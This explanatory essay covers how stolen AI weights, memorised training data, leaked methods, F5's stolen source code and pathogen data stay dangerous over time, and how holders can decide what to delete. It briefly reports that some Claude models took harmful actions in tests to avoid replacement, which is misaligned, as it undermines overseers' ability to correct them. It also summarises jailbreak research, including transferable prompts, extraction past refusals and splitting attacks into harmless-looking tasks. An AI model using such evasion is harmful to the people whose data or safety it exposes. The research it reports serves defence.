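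Claude Mythos Preview was a model of this kind. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that similarly capable models had "now arrived". They are Anthropic researchers writing about a competitor's model, and GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, so by then a thief would also have gained little advantage from having a model without safeguards.

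Harm from AI can grow even as a stolen model becomes unimportant. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Suppose one gang with a stolen model carries out 10 break-ins a year, and free models of the same quality later allow other criminals to carry out 990 a year. The stolen model then accounts for only 1% of the break-ins, so the victims of the theft can reasonably worry less about the stolen file. But the danger hasn't passed, because there are 100 times as many break-ins as before.

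A lead of a few months may also be enough to do serious harm. Nevo answered the obsolescence argument by saying that if someone can use a model "to do something terrible", it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A thief who stole the model in April could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Any hospital records the thief copied in those months would still be stolen after the model was out of date.

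Nevo also suggested in 2024 that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise be. That is hard to reconcile with open-weight models trailing by months, unless the attacker cannot use those models or has stolen something far ahead of what is public. For misuse of a model's abilities, it now seems reasonable to assume that weights stay sensitive for about a year, and longer if the model is unreleased or has abilities that open developers filter out.

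### Training data that old weights still contain

A model's abilities go out of date much faster than the private information it may have memorised. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. If a passage is distinctive or appears many times, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word.

The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the passage's tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 90%, the model will produce a particular 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%). At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities for a passage they suspect the model memorized, without generating thousands of samples.

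OpenAI finished publishing the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later generated 600,000 samples of text from it, examined 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training data. One included a real person's name, address, email and phone number. Most people would now consider GPT-2 very weak, but anyone can still download it and search for more memorised data.

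In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which surveys this work, notes that fine-tuning can also make a model reveal training data. A company can refuse to let suspicious customers fine-tune its model, but it cannot stop someone who has the weights. According to the survey, larger models tend to leak more, and having several saved versions of a model also increases the risk. A thief who took two versions in separate break-ins might therefore learn more than from either alone.

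A model's weights can contain a nearly complete copy of a book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that the book's opening words were enough to extract almost all of it. Meta had published those weights in July 2024, before it was clear how much of the book they contained.

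*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained long, nearly verbatim passages from closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safeguards made a large difference. The researchers got about 96% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its refusals, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. GPT-4.1's weights may still contain more of the book, and a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

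These studies examined different models, so they don't measure how much more text can be extracted from the same weights as methods improve. Famous books are also easy to recover because the internet is full of copies and quotations. A private letter that appeared once in the training data is much less likely to be recoverable. But Carlini's team recovered some text that appeared in only one document, and even one leaked passage can harm the person it concerns.

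Memorisation also makes deleting chat logs less effective. If a company has trained a model on a user's conversations, fragments may survive in the weights, and removing particular data from a trained model is difficult. The weights then stay sensitive for as long as the most sensitive information anyone can extract from them. A diagnosis memorised by a 2023 model may still matter in 2050, when nobody would want the model for anything else.

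### Design choices and shared weaknesses

A competitor can also learn something from stolen weights about how the developer builds models. The sizes of the tables of numbers show roughly how many layers the model has and how wide they are, though Nevo notes that a thief cannot always work out the full design from them. The weights reveal only part of the developer's algorithmic insight, because they don't record the failed experiments or the training recipe. This information becomes less useful as the developer's methods change and as other companies publish similar designs.

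An old model may help attackers find weaknesses in its successors. Companies often reuse training data and methods from one model to the next, so a prompt that defeats the old model's safeguards may also work on the new one. An attacker with the old weights can search for such prompts on their own hardware, where the company cannot see the failed attempts.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues tested a similar idea by using the weights of open models, mainly Vicuna, to construct prompts that overcame refusals, then trying the same prompts on closed models. The prompts worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. The researchers suggested this might be because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. If so, a model's successor could share even more of its weaknesses.

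Even a partial copy of a model can help an attacker. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), researchers reconstructed some layers of small image-recognition models from the hardware's power use and trained the remaining layers themselves. Altered images that fooled these partial copies were more likely to fool the original than images designed with a copy trained from scratch. This is only weak evidence about language models and their successors, since the researchers used tiny models and attacked the same ones they had partly copied.

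A developer whose old weights have been stolen or leaked can still use its own copy to look for these weaknesses. It can collect prompts that defeat the old model and test them on each new model before release. It could not do this if it had deleted its copy after retiring the model.

### Deleting or preserving retired models

When a company retires a model, it stops offering the model to users but usually keeps the weights. Storage cost is rarely a reason to delete them. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Keeping the model available to the public costs far more, because it takes AI chips that could be running a newer model.

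In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said it would interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though the company did not promise to act on them.

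Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some users value a particular model and lose something when it disappears.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic described as more speculative.

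Research seems to be the strongest reason to keep retired weights. If a model from 2025 turns out to have written insecure code for thousands of companies, investigators will want to run that same model to see what else it got wrong. Training a replacement on the same data would not reproduce it exactly. Old weights can also serve as evidence, much as old ChatGPT logs did in the New York Times case.

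The other reasons are harder to assess. Users benefit from preserved weights only if the company runs the model again, which deletion would make impossible. A promise of preservation might make a model less likely to resist replacement, but only if information about the promise reaches the model and affects its behavior, and Anthropic did not present evidence that this happens. Nobody has a reliable test for whether models have interests of their own. Given that uncertainty, preservation is a sensible precaution, because storage is cheap and the company can still delete the weights later.

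Deletion also has advantages, because it removes a target for thieves and any personal data in the weights, provided the company finds every copy. It doesn't affect copies that others already have, including every download of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

For most retired models, the risk of misuse will fall within a year or so as free models overtake them. The memorised data and shared weaknesses remain, but a thief needs a copy to exploit them. So a developer can keep one encrypted copy offline and delete the copies on its servers, where a break-in is most likely. It can also delete most of the intermediate versions saved during training, because they have had no users and may help a thief extract more data from the final model.

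A company should guard a retired model as closely as a current one if the retired model still has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model matches. The argument for deleting a model is much stronger if the company trained it on medical records without permission, or on material the company has promised to erase, because the people in those records gain nothing from keeping the model and bear most of the risk.

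## Leaked research, source code and biological data

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model but learns only part of how to build the next one. The rest is in the developer's code, its research notes and what its staff know. This knowledge, like biological data, can leak long before anyone can misuse it. A group can't use a leaked training method until it can afford to train a model, and an attacker can't use stolen source code until they can find a flaw in it. Data about viruses can't improve an AI model until somebody builds one that can learn from it.

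### How AI methods leak

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) groups these insights by when developers use them. Some, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improve training. Others, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers, improve a model after its main training. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it, for example by giving it tools.

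Their study, published by RAND, explains why such knowledge is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers and watch for anyone copying terabytes of data. Its methods are spread across code, documents, messages, slides and people's memories, and a thief needs only one of these. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, more than anyone could memorize. But important secrets can be much smaller. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

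The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at a conference or to a friend. They also thought that exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees gave even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 a realistic chance of success. These ratings are opinions and don't show how often each kind of theft happens.

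An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may also leak a restricted technique by explaining it to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Other insights become partly public when a product is released. Once a company releases a model that reasons before answering, rivals know that the approach works, even if they still have to work out how to train one.

### How long a stolen method stays valuable

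Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who stole RLHF before its inventors described it publicly would have had no model to run but could have improved each model they trained afterward.

The thief also needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a method like that. AI that can write and test training code may reduce the need for engineers, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. Whether an old leak becomes dangerous therefore depends largely on whether the thief can afford to use the method before everyone else has it.

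The RAND study cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the computing needed falls by roughly a factor of three each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

Suppose a model costs C to train with published methods, the thief can spend B, and the cost halves every h months. By the same reasoning as for the stalker who waits for a cheaper way to unmask an account, the thief can afford the model after h × log₂(C/B) months. A secret method that divides the cost by k shortens the wait to h × log₂(C/(kB)) months. If the thief still can't afford the model today even with the secret, the secret saves

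h × log₂(k) months

If the model costs $640 million and the thief has $10 million, the cost has to halve six times before the thief can afford it. At eight months per halving, that takes 48 months. A stolen method that cuts the cost to a quarter shortens the wait to 32 months. But if another company publishes the same method in month 20, the theft makes no difference, because everyone has the method before the thief can afford to use it.

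A thief with $160 million could train the model immediately instead of waiting 16 months. Leaks to large companies and governments therefore matter most in the first months. A small group may not be able to afford the computing power until the secret it stole is public, but it could sell the secret to someone richer.

Faster progress shortens the advantage. If costs halved every four months, the same fourfold saving would be worth eight months instead of 16. The estimate that costs halve every eight months is also uncertain. The study by Anson Ho and colleagues that produced it gave a range of about 5 to 14 months, which would make the secret worth between 10 and 28 months. The study also covers models that are now at least three years old, and averages over many methods, some of which saved far more than others.

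A method can nevertheless become more valuable as computing grows. Halving the cost of training saves $5 million for a developer that would otherwise spend $10 million, and $500 million for one that would spend $1 billion. Some methods also help large models more than small ones. If a secret method cuts training costs by a factor of 2 for models of the size a thief can afford now, and by a factor of 8 for the size they can afford in two years, its value in the formula rises from 8 months to 24. But the thief benefits from this increase only if nobody else discovers the method first.

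Better methods can greatly reduce the computing that AI models need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, and analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. A leaked record of which experiments failed could therefore save a rival more than the cost of the final run.

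Some methods need so little computing that even a small group could use them the day they leaked. For example, a way of fine-tuning or prompting a free model might give it a dangerous ability for a few hundred dollars. The RAND study takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and most general improvements spread within a few years. But delaying the spread of a method that makes dangerous work easier, even by a year, could give governments time to prepare, provided other researchers don't publish it first.

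### The theft from F5

The American company F5 makes BIG-IP, a range of devices and software that organisations place between the internet and their systems. BIG-IP directs incoming traffic and can check who is allowed in. In August 2025 F5 discovered that an intruder had got into its network.

F5 did not tell the public for about two months. It said in a filing to the US securities regulator that the Justice Department had determined on 12 September that a delay was warranted. On 15 October F5 announced that an intruder working for a foreign state had copied information about flaws it had not yet made public, along with part of BIG-IP's source code, the readable text that programmers write.

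CISA issued *ED 26-01* (2025), an emergency directive to US federal agencies, the same day. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for those agencies, quoted CISA's reasoning in a notice, *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). CISA thought the source code could give the thief "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software". The thief could look for unknown flaws by reading the code (static analysis) or by running it and watching what happens (dynamic analysis). FedRAMP asked cloud providers to install the latest fixes by 22 October, disconnect devices that F5 no longer supported, and close off control pages that anyone on the internet could reach.

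Someone who steals a description of an unfixed flaw can start building an attack that day, so z, the capability arrival time, is close to zero. The description loses most of its value once customers install the fix. Source code, however, can become more dangerous each time better tools for finding flaws appear, because it may contain flaws that nobody has found, not even the company that wrote it.

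F5 released fixed versions when it announced the theft. A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported 24,000 downloads of the new versions. The company had seen no evidence that anyone was exploiting the stolen flaw records, and outside reviewers supported its finding that the intruder had not altered its software. The download count doesn't show how many devices were safe, because a customer may install one download on many machines or never install it.

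### The flaw that attackers later exploited

One of the flaws F5 announced in October was CVE-2025-53521 (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws). F5 initially thought an attacker could use it only to disrupt a device. NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), an alert from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, gives the flaw's original severity score as 7.5 out of 10.

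In March 2026, after receiving new information, F5 announced that the flaw could let an attacker run commands on a device without logging in, and raised its severity score to 9.8. On 27 March CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that the Dutch cybersecurity centre had also seen attackers use it. The October fix worked, but F5 did not state in its advisory when the attacks began.

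No public evidence shows that the attackers used anything from the F5 theft. MITRE's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes F5's description and CISA's notice of exploitation, neither of which mentions the theft or AI. *F5 security advisory (AV25-669)* (2025), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, covers both the theft and the later attacks without connecting them.

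Two security companies make stronger claims. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, calls a link "highly likely" and names a Chinese espionage group, but gives no technical evidence that the attackers used stolen files. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* also concludes that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data".

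They may be right. F5 confirmed that its October updates fixed serious flaws described in the stolen files, without saying which ones. The thieves would have had a head start on any flaw in those files. But the attackers could also have found this flaw without the files. Anyone can compare a program before and after a fix to see what changed, and often work out the flaw from that. F5 had released this fix five months before it confirmed the attacks. Evidence of attacks from before 15 October 2025 would make a link to the theft much more likely.

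Whoever was responsible, the case shows that the danger of a known flaw can change even when the code stays the same. A customer who postponed the October update because the flaw seemed only moderately serious had a device that outsiders could take over. Updating late might not have been enough, because Help Net Security reports that intruders tampered with the tool that checks whether a BIG-IP device is intact, and sometimes kept their malicious software only in memory, where a search of the disk would miss it.

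In September 2026 F5 fixed another serious flaw in the same part of BIG-IP. Constantin (2026), in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, calls it a zero-day, meaning that attackers used it before a fix was available, and reports that more than 15,000 installations were potentially at risk. CESNET's *F5 BIG-IP opravuje aktivně zneužívanou zranitelnost*, a Czech advisory, lists 17.1.0 and 17.5.0 among the affected versions. Both were already in use when F5 announced the theft, so the thieves may have had the flawed code for a year or more before F5 fixed it. This shows how long a serious flaw can survive in stolen code, though it doesn't mean that the thieves found this one or that the September attackers had the code.

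### Searching stolen code with AI

Companies usually sell software as compiled code, which computers can run but people find hard to read. Source code keeps the names programmers gave to each part and the comments explaining what it should do. These make the software easier to understand, which helps both human attackers and language models.

Before AI could search stolen source code for flaws, an attacker needed skilled people to read it, and they might spend weeks on one part of a large product. A model can read all of the code and test thousands of possible flaws. The thief can do this unobserved on a private copy, and repeat the search whenever a better model comes out. Defenders using Claude Mythos Preview have already shown how much such searches can find, and AI is quickly getting better at completing long security tasks.

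A vendor whose source code has leaked can run the same models on its own copy as the attackers do, and can change its product so that the stolen information no longer applies. People whose DNA or private messages have leaked can't make that kind of change.

Suppose that the stolen code contains 100 serious flaws, and that a new model helps the thief find 40 of them. If the vendor's search also finds 40, but the two searches are independent, they will have about 16 flaws in common (40% of 40). After the vendor fixes everything it has found, the thief still has about 24 flaws that work on every device. If the vendor uses the same model in the same way, it might find 36 of the thief's 40, leaving only four. So a vendor whose code has been stolen should probably run every strong model that a thief might use, including the free ones, as soon as each is released.

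Customers also have to install the fixes. If 20% of devices don't get the updates, all 40 of the thief's flaws still work on those devices. Other attackers also learn from the fixes. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, for example, started from published fixes. A fix can therefore put customers who don't install it quickly in more danger than before.

Some devices never get fixes. F5 did not assess whether CVE-2025-53521 affects versions that have reached the end of technical support, so owners can't assume those versions are safe. For these devices, x, the sensitivity lifetime of the stolen code, lasts until somebody unplugs them. For a supported product, it lasts until the vendor has fixed or replaced the flawed code and customers have updated. That can take many years, because vendors often reuse old code in new versions.

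The stolen source code should still lose some of its special value as AI improves, because models are also getting better at analysing compiled programs, which anyone who buys the product can examine. If models eventually find flaws in compiled programs almost as easily as in source code, the F5 thieves will have little advantage over an ordinary customer with a strong model. As with stolen weights, the danger to everyone using the product would grow even as the thieves' advantage shrank.

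Anyone, including attackers, can read open-source code, but its publishers often benefit from outsiders who report flaws. A company whose private code has leaked faces the same attackers without that help. In October 2025, F5 responded to the theft of its source code by planning a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Bug bounties are likely to work best when the company also lets trusted researchers see the source code, since otherwise the thieves know more about the product than the outsiders trying to protect it.

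### Five levels for biological data

Leaked data that would help someone design a dangerous virus could remain sensitive for decades. A vendor can fix a software flaw within days, but a vaccine, the nearest equivalent for a virus, usually takes much longer to develop and protects only the people who have received it.

Biologists now train AI models on genetic sequences and proteins, much as other developers train models on text. These models could help design medicines and vaccines, but they might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. More than 100 researchers at a recent conference endorsed controls on data to prevent this.

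*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which rank data by what an AI model could learn from it. The controls become stricter at each level. BDLs are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar names.

| Level | Broad category of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
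| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | The provider manages and records access |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must also prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that are likely to infect humans | Users must also get approval for what they plan to do |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than natural forms, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Users must also pass advance screening |

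For the top two levels, researchers would work inside trusted research environments, secure systems that let them analyse data without taking it away.

These levels would apply before developers could get the data, whereas most AI safety rules apply later, to a model's training, weights or answers. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting access to data may be one of the most effective ways to intervene, because computing and programming skills are now widely available, while producing new biological data still takes money and expertise.

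### What happened when developers left data out

Part of the evidence that training data matters comes from models whose developers left some out. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2 is a similar model for genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, including humans, and it predicted the effects of changes to the genomes of human viruses poorly.

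Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. They tested it on similar sequences that they had kept back, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ)

Here N is the number of letters in the sequence, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at position i. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a perplexity of 4. A model that always gave the correct letter a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

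Fine-tuning reduced Evo 2's perplexity on the sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model also did better than the original on one test of predicting how changes in a virus affect its behaviour. Leaving the data out had therefore weakened the model, but someone with both the model and the missing data could restore some of the lost capability.

A leaked dataset can become more dangerous each time somebody releases a better model, because a thief can fine-tune that model on the data without having to build it. If the model's weights are public, nobody can prevent this by changing its training data afterwards.

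Bloomfield and colleagues call this evidence early. Predicting the next letter of a genome is also very different from designing a working virus, so a better prediction score does not show that a model can design one. The experiments do support a narrower claim that biological models, like others, are usually bad at subjects missing from their training data.

### If sequences alone are enough

These experiments did not test the assumption behind the higher levels, which is that functional data is more dangerous than a virus's genetic sequence. Functional data records what the virus does, such as how well it infects a certain kind of cell. The proposal's reasoning is that cells and bodies are so complicated that a model may be unable to work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone.

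This assumption may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will reproduce or survive. If models can learn the rest from enough sequences, the researchers accept that the levels would need revision.

The Evo 2 experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously, because it used sequences without functional data. The proposal would put such sequences in BDL-1, the lowest level with any restrictions. The improvement doesn't prove that BDL-1 data is as useful as functional data, because the researchers didn't compare the two. A better test would be to train copies of one model on each kind of data and compare how much they improve.

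No one yet knows how much of a virus's behaviour could be worked out from its genome and the other genomes in public databases. If the answer is a great deal, material that scientists have shared freely for decades could become sensitive because of a new model.

### Objections to restricting the data

An obvious objection is that the rules Bloomfield and colleagues propose would cover only newly created data. Anyone could still download the sequences that are public today and fine-tune an open-weight model on them.

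Their reply is that the most worrying new data is expensive to produce, so controlling it could still make a difference. How much depends on how quickly data accumulates. If the amount of functional data doubles every three years, restrictions that started today would cover half of it after three years and three-quarters after six. They would still achieve little if the quarter that was already public was enough to train a dangerous model. The case for restricting new data is therefore strongest for kinds of data that scientists have only begun to collect.

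Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak, when laboratories in many countries need the same data within days. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health already control access to human genetic data. They can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. It would also guarantee researchers a quick decision and let them appeal to an independent body. These are sensible answers, but even with this exemption, scientists may need data before anyone has recognised an outbreak as significant, when early work on a vaccine could save the most time. Officials also cannot make the data secret again after the outbreak ends. Sharing it may still be right, because the outbreak is already harming people and the data may never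 be misused.

Scientists might also object that they cannot tell which level applies to their work. Under existing US rules, they must sometimes judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen, and two careful people could disagree. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board to write objective rules naming the types and amounts of data that each level covers. Their own descriptions of the levels also use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", so the board would still have to work out most of the objective rules.

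The rules would need to cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants, and other countries would have to adopt similar ones. Otherwise a laboratory could publish restricted data abroad, and a single public copy would be enough to make it available to anyone. International agreement would be difficult to reach, but a country acting alone could still prevent its own laboratories from releasing some of the most dangerous data. It would lose little by doing so if the rules left nearly all biological data unrestricted.

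## Deciding what to keep and for how long

Most holders have nothing like the Biosecurity Data Levels to tell them how dangerous their material is. A university with old interviews or a company with old chat logs has to work it out for itself. It can do so in six steps:

1. List what it holds and where every copy is.
2. Name the purpose that each item still serves.
3. Estimate the harm that each item could do while it stays sensitive.
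4. Compare keeping the item, keeping less of it and deleting it.
5. Set an end date.
6. Choose the events that will force an earlier review.

The first two steps cost little and often make the others unnecessary.

### Copies and purposes

Suppose a university holds 50,000 interviews about people's working lives, with codes in place of names. Its list of the data should include the audio recordings, transcripts, backups, and the file that connects codes to names. The company that typed the transcripts and researchers who have moved to other universities may still have copies. Someone may also have pasted interviews into an AI tool whose provider keeps logs. Copies that the university can't get back belong on a separate list.

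Each item then needs a purpose specific enough that somebody can tell when it has ended. "Future research" is too vague because it never ends. The researchers may need the audio only until someone has checked the transcripts, and the file of names only if they plan to contact participants again. The university could then delete both, except for a few names it needs for testing, without estimating anything. That would remove the most dangerous items, since the file of names identifies everyone at once and the audio exposes their voices.

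The transcripts are a harder case because other researchers may want to use them to check the published findings or study questions the original team didn't think of.

### What a thief could do with the transcripts

Lermen and colleagues tried an agent on Anthropic's interviews with 125 scientists and estimate that it correctly identified at least nine of them, or 7.2%. If a thief had the same success rate and paid $2 per attempt, which is within the range of the team's costs, trying all 50,000 transcripts would cost $100,000 and identify roughly 3,600 people, at about $28 each. If costs halved every year and the success rate stayed the same, the cost per person would fall to about $14 after one year, 87 cents after five and 3 cents after ten.

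Even today, a careful thief could pay less than $28 per person identified. Lermen's team tried only the 33 interviews in which the scientists had discussed their past research. If the same share of the university's transcripts looked promising, and the thief could pick them out cheaply, the thief would need only 13,200 attempts, costing $26,400, or about $7 per person identified. The agent also gave two wrong names for every nine right ones, so the thief would wrongly name about 800 people, some of whom might be blamed for things they never said.

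The success rate is less certain than the price. The 7.2% estimate comes from only 125 interviews, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 4% to 13%, or 1,900 to 6,600 people. Wen and Li found a rate of 3.4% across all the professions in Anthropic's interviews. At that rate, the thief would identify about 1,700 people at $58 each. But better models could push the rate far above 7.2% while the university still has the archive.

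None of this happens unless somebody steals the transcripts. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance over n years is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 9.6% over ten years. The 1% is an assumption, and few universities have suffered enough thefts to measure their own rate. The ten-year chance would be about 40% if the annual chance were 5%, and about 1% if it were 0.1%.

The chance of theft and the success rate that models eventually reach therefore affect the answer most. The price of identifying each person matters mainly in the first few years. A blackmailer who would pay $10 per person identified would find the archive too expensive today, but not in 18 months. After that, a lower price would make little difference to the participants unless it attracted more thieves.

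### Testing a sample with current models

The university can try to identify people in a sample of its own transcripts, using the best models available, instead of relying on a success rate from another archive. At $2 per attempt, testing 500 transcripts would cost $1,000. If the agent identified 36 people, the 95% range for the identification rate across the whole archive would be about 5% to 10%. If it identified nobody in a sample of 300, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but in an archive of 50,000, 1% is 500 people.

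Unlike outside researchers, a university that still has its file of names can check each guess automatically. It should run the first test before deleting that file, then keep only the names in the sample so it can repeat the test later.

The test could itself expose people, so it needs safeguards:

- An ethics committee should approve it first, and participants who have agreed to take part should make up as much of the sample as possible.
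- The model should run on the university's own computers or under a contract that bars the provider from storing the text.
- Software should compare each guess with the true name and record only whether it was right. Nobody needs to read the guesses, and the university should delete them afterwards.

Web searches are hard to make safe, because a search for an unusual job and a small town may reveal to the search company whom the interview is about. The university could search a downloaded collection of public profiles instead, but this would understate what a thief could find by searching the whole web.

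A refusal by a commercial model doesn't mean that a transcript is safe. In the Lermen team's test, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or without an answer. Li had already got past safeguards by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The university should count refusals separately and repeat the refused attempts with an open-weight model, as a thief would.

### Keeping, reducing or deleting

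Let q be the chance of theft in a year, N the number of people in the archive, r the share of them whom a thief could identify before the material stops being sensitive, and H the average harm to each person identified. Keeping the archive for one more year adds an expected harm of

q × N × r × H

If H is $1,000, this comes to $36,000 a year at the present success rate of 7.2%, and $250,000 at 50%. A thief can keep the file and wait for better models, so the university should use the highest rate it expects while the interviews could still hurt someone. Keeping the archive makes sense only if another year of having it is worth more than the expected harm.

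Any price put on a lost job or a ruined friendship is crude. And the participants bear the harm, while researchers and the public get most of the benefit. But the university can compare its options without knowing H, because H is about the same for all of them. The table assumes that moving the archive offline cuts the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.1%.

| Option | Chance of theft | People identified if stolen, at 7.2% | People identified if stolen, at 50% |
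|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything online for ten years | 9.6% | 3,600 | 25,000 |
| Keep everything online for one year, then delete it | 1% | 3,600 | 25,000 |
| Keep everything offline for ten years | 1% | 3,600 | 25,000 |
| Keep a random 5,000 offline for ten years | 1% | 360 | 2,500 |

If the offline figure is right, ten years offline carries no more risk of theft than one year online. Many holders could therefore get most of the benefit of early deletion and still keep the material. The figure is optimistic for an archive that people use every week, because each use needs a connected computer or a working copy.

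A random sample of 5,000 is enough to study common experiences, but it might include only one or two people with a rare job or illness. The university could instead delete the transcripts that are easiest to link to a person. All nine people the Lermen team's agent identified had discussed their past research, so deleting similar interviews would remove about a quarter of the archive. But the agent never tried the other 92 interviews, and a stronger model might find different clues in them. Removing one type of participant would also bias later studies.

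### End dates and early reviews

The end date should follow from the purpose. If the last paper from the project is due in 2028 and other researchers should have five years to check it, the date is 2033. On that date the university should delete the transcripts unless somebody gives a reason to keep them and repeats the estimate. If deletion requires a new decision, busy people will tend to put it off. The university also has to make the holder of a specific post responsible, because the researchers who set the date may have left by then.

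Some events should bring the review forward:

- **A new model.** Developers release models too often for a full review each time. The university can rerun its test sample when a model is clearly better than the last one it tried, and at least every six months. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised nearly twice as many Reddit users as a model released less than two months before it, so a yearly test could miss a lot.
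- **A published attack.** If researchers identify people in similar material, the university should try their method on its own sample.
- **A breach.** This includes thefts from anyone else who has a copy, and leaks of other data that a thief could combine with the transcripts, such as a professional body's membership list.
- **A change of owner.** A buyer may have different plans for the data, as 23andMe's customers had reason to fear when the company went bankrupt.

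The university should decide in advance what it will do with the results. For example, it could move the archive offline if the test identifies 5% of people, and delete it if the rate reaches 25%. The right limits depend on what people said in the interviews. If the university waits for the result before choosing a limit, researchers who want to keep the archive will be tempted to set it just above the result.

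### The case for deleting early

Schneier (2016), in *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?*, argued for deleting data at a time when companies were saving everything in the hope that it would someday make money. He called data a "toxic asset" because many people want it, nobody can secure it completely, and losing it is expensive. TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, had just lost £60 million and more than 100,000 customers after a data theft.

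The best argument for deletion is that theft cannot be undone. A hospital can guard a file perfectly for nine years and still have it stolen in the tenth. Deletion also does not require predicting what future models will be able to do, because no model can exploit a file once every copy is gone.

Deletion also prevents accidents, because an employee can't email a deleted file to the wrong person. *Privacy in the Age of AI* reviewed 45 studies. All of them mentioned human error as a risk, and 15 mentioned keeping data longer than necessary. These counts don't measure how often either problem occurs.

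Stored data can also be a legal liability. Bloomberg Law reported that several lawyers thought OpenAI might have avoided its dispute over users' privacy if it had collected less data and kept it for less time. Kenneth Suh, one of the lawyers interviewed, pointed out that records useful to an AI business can also become evidence in a lawsuit.

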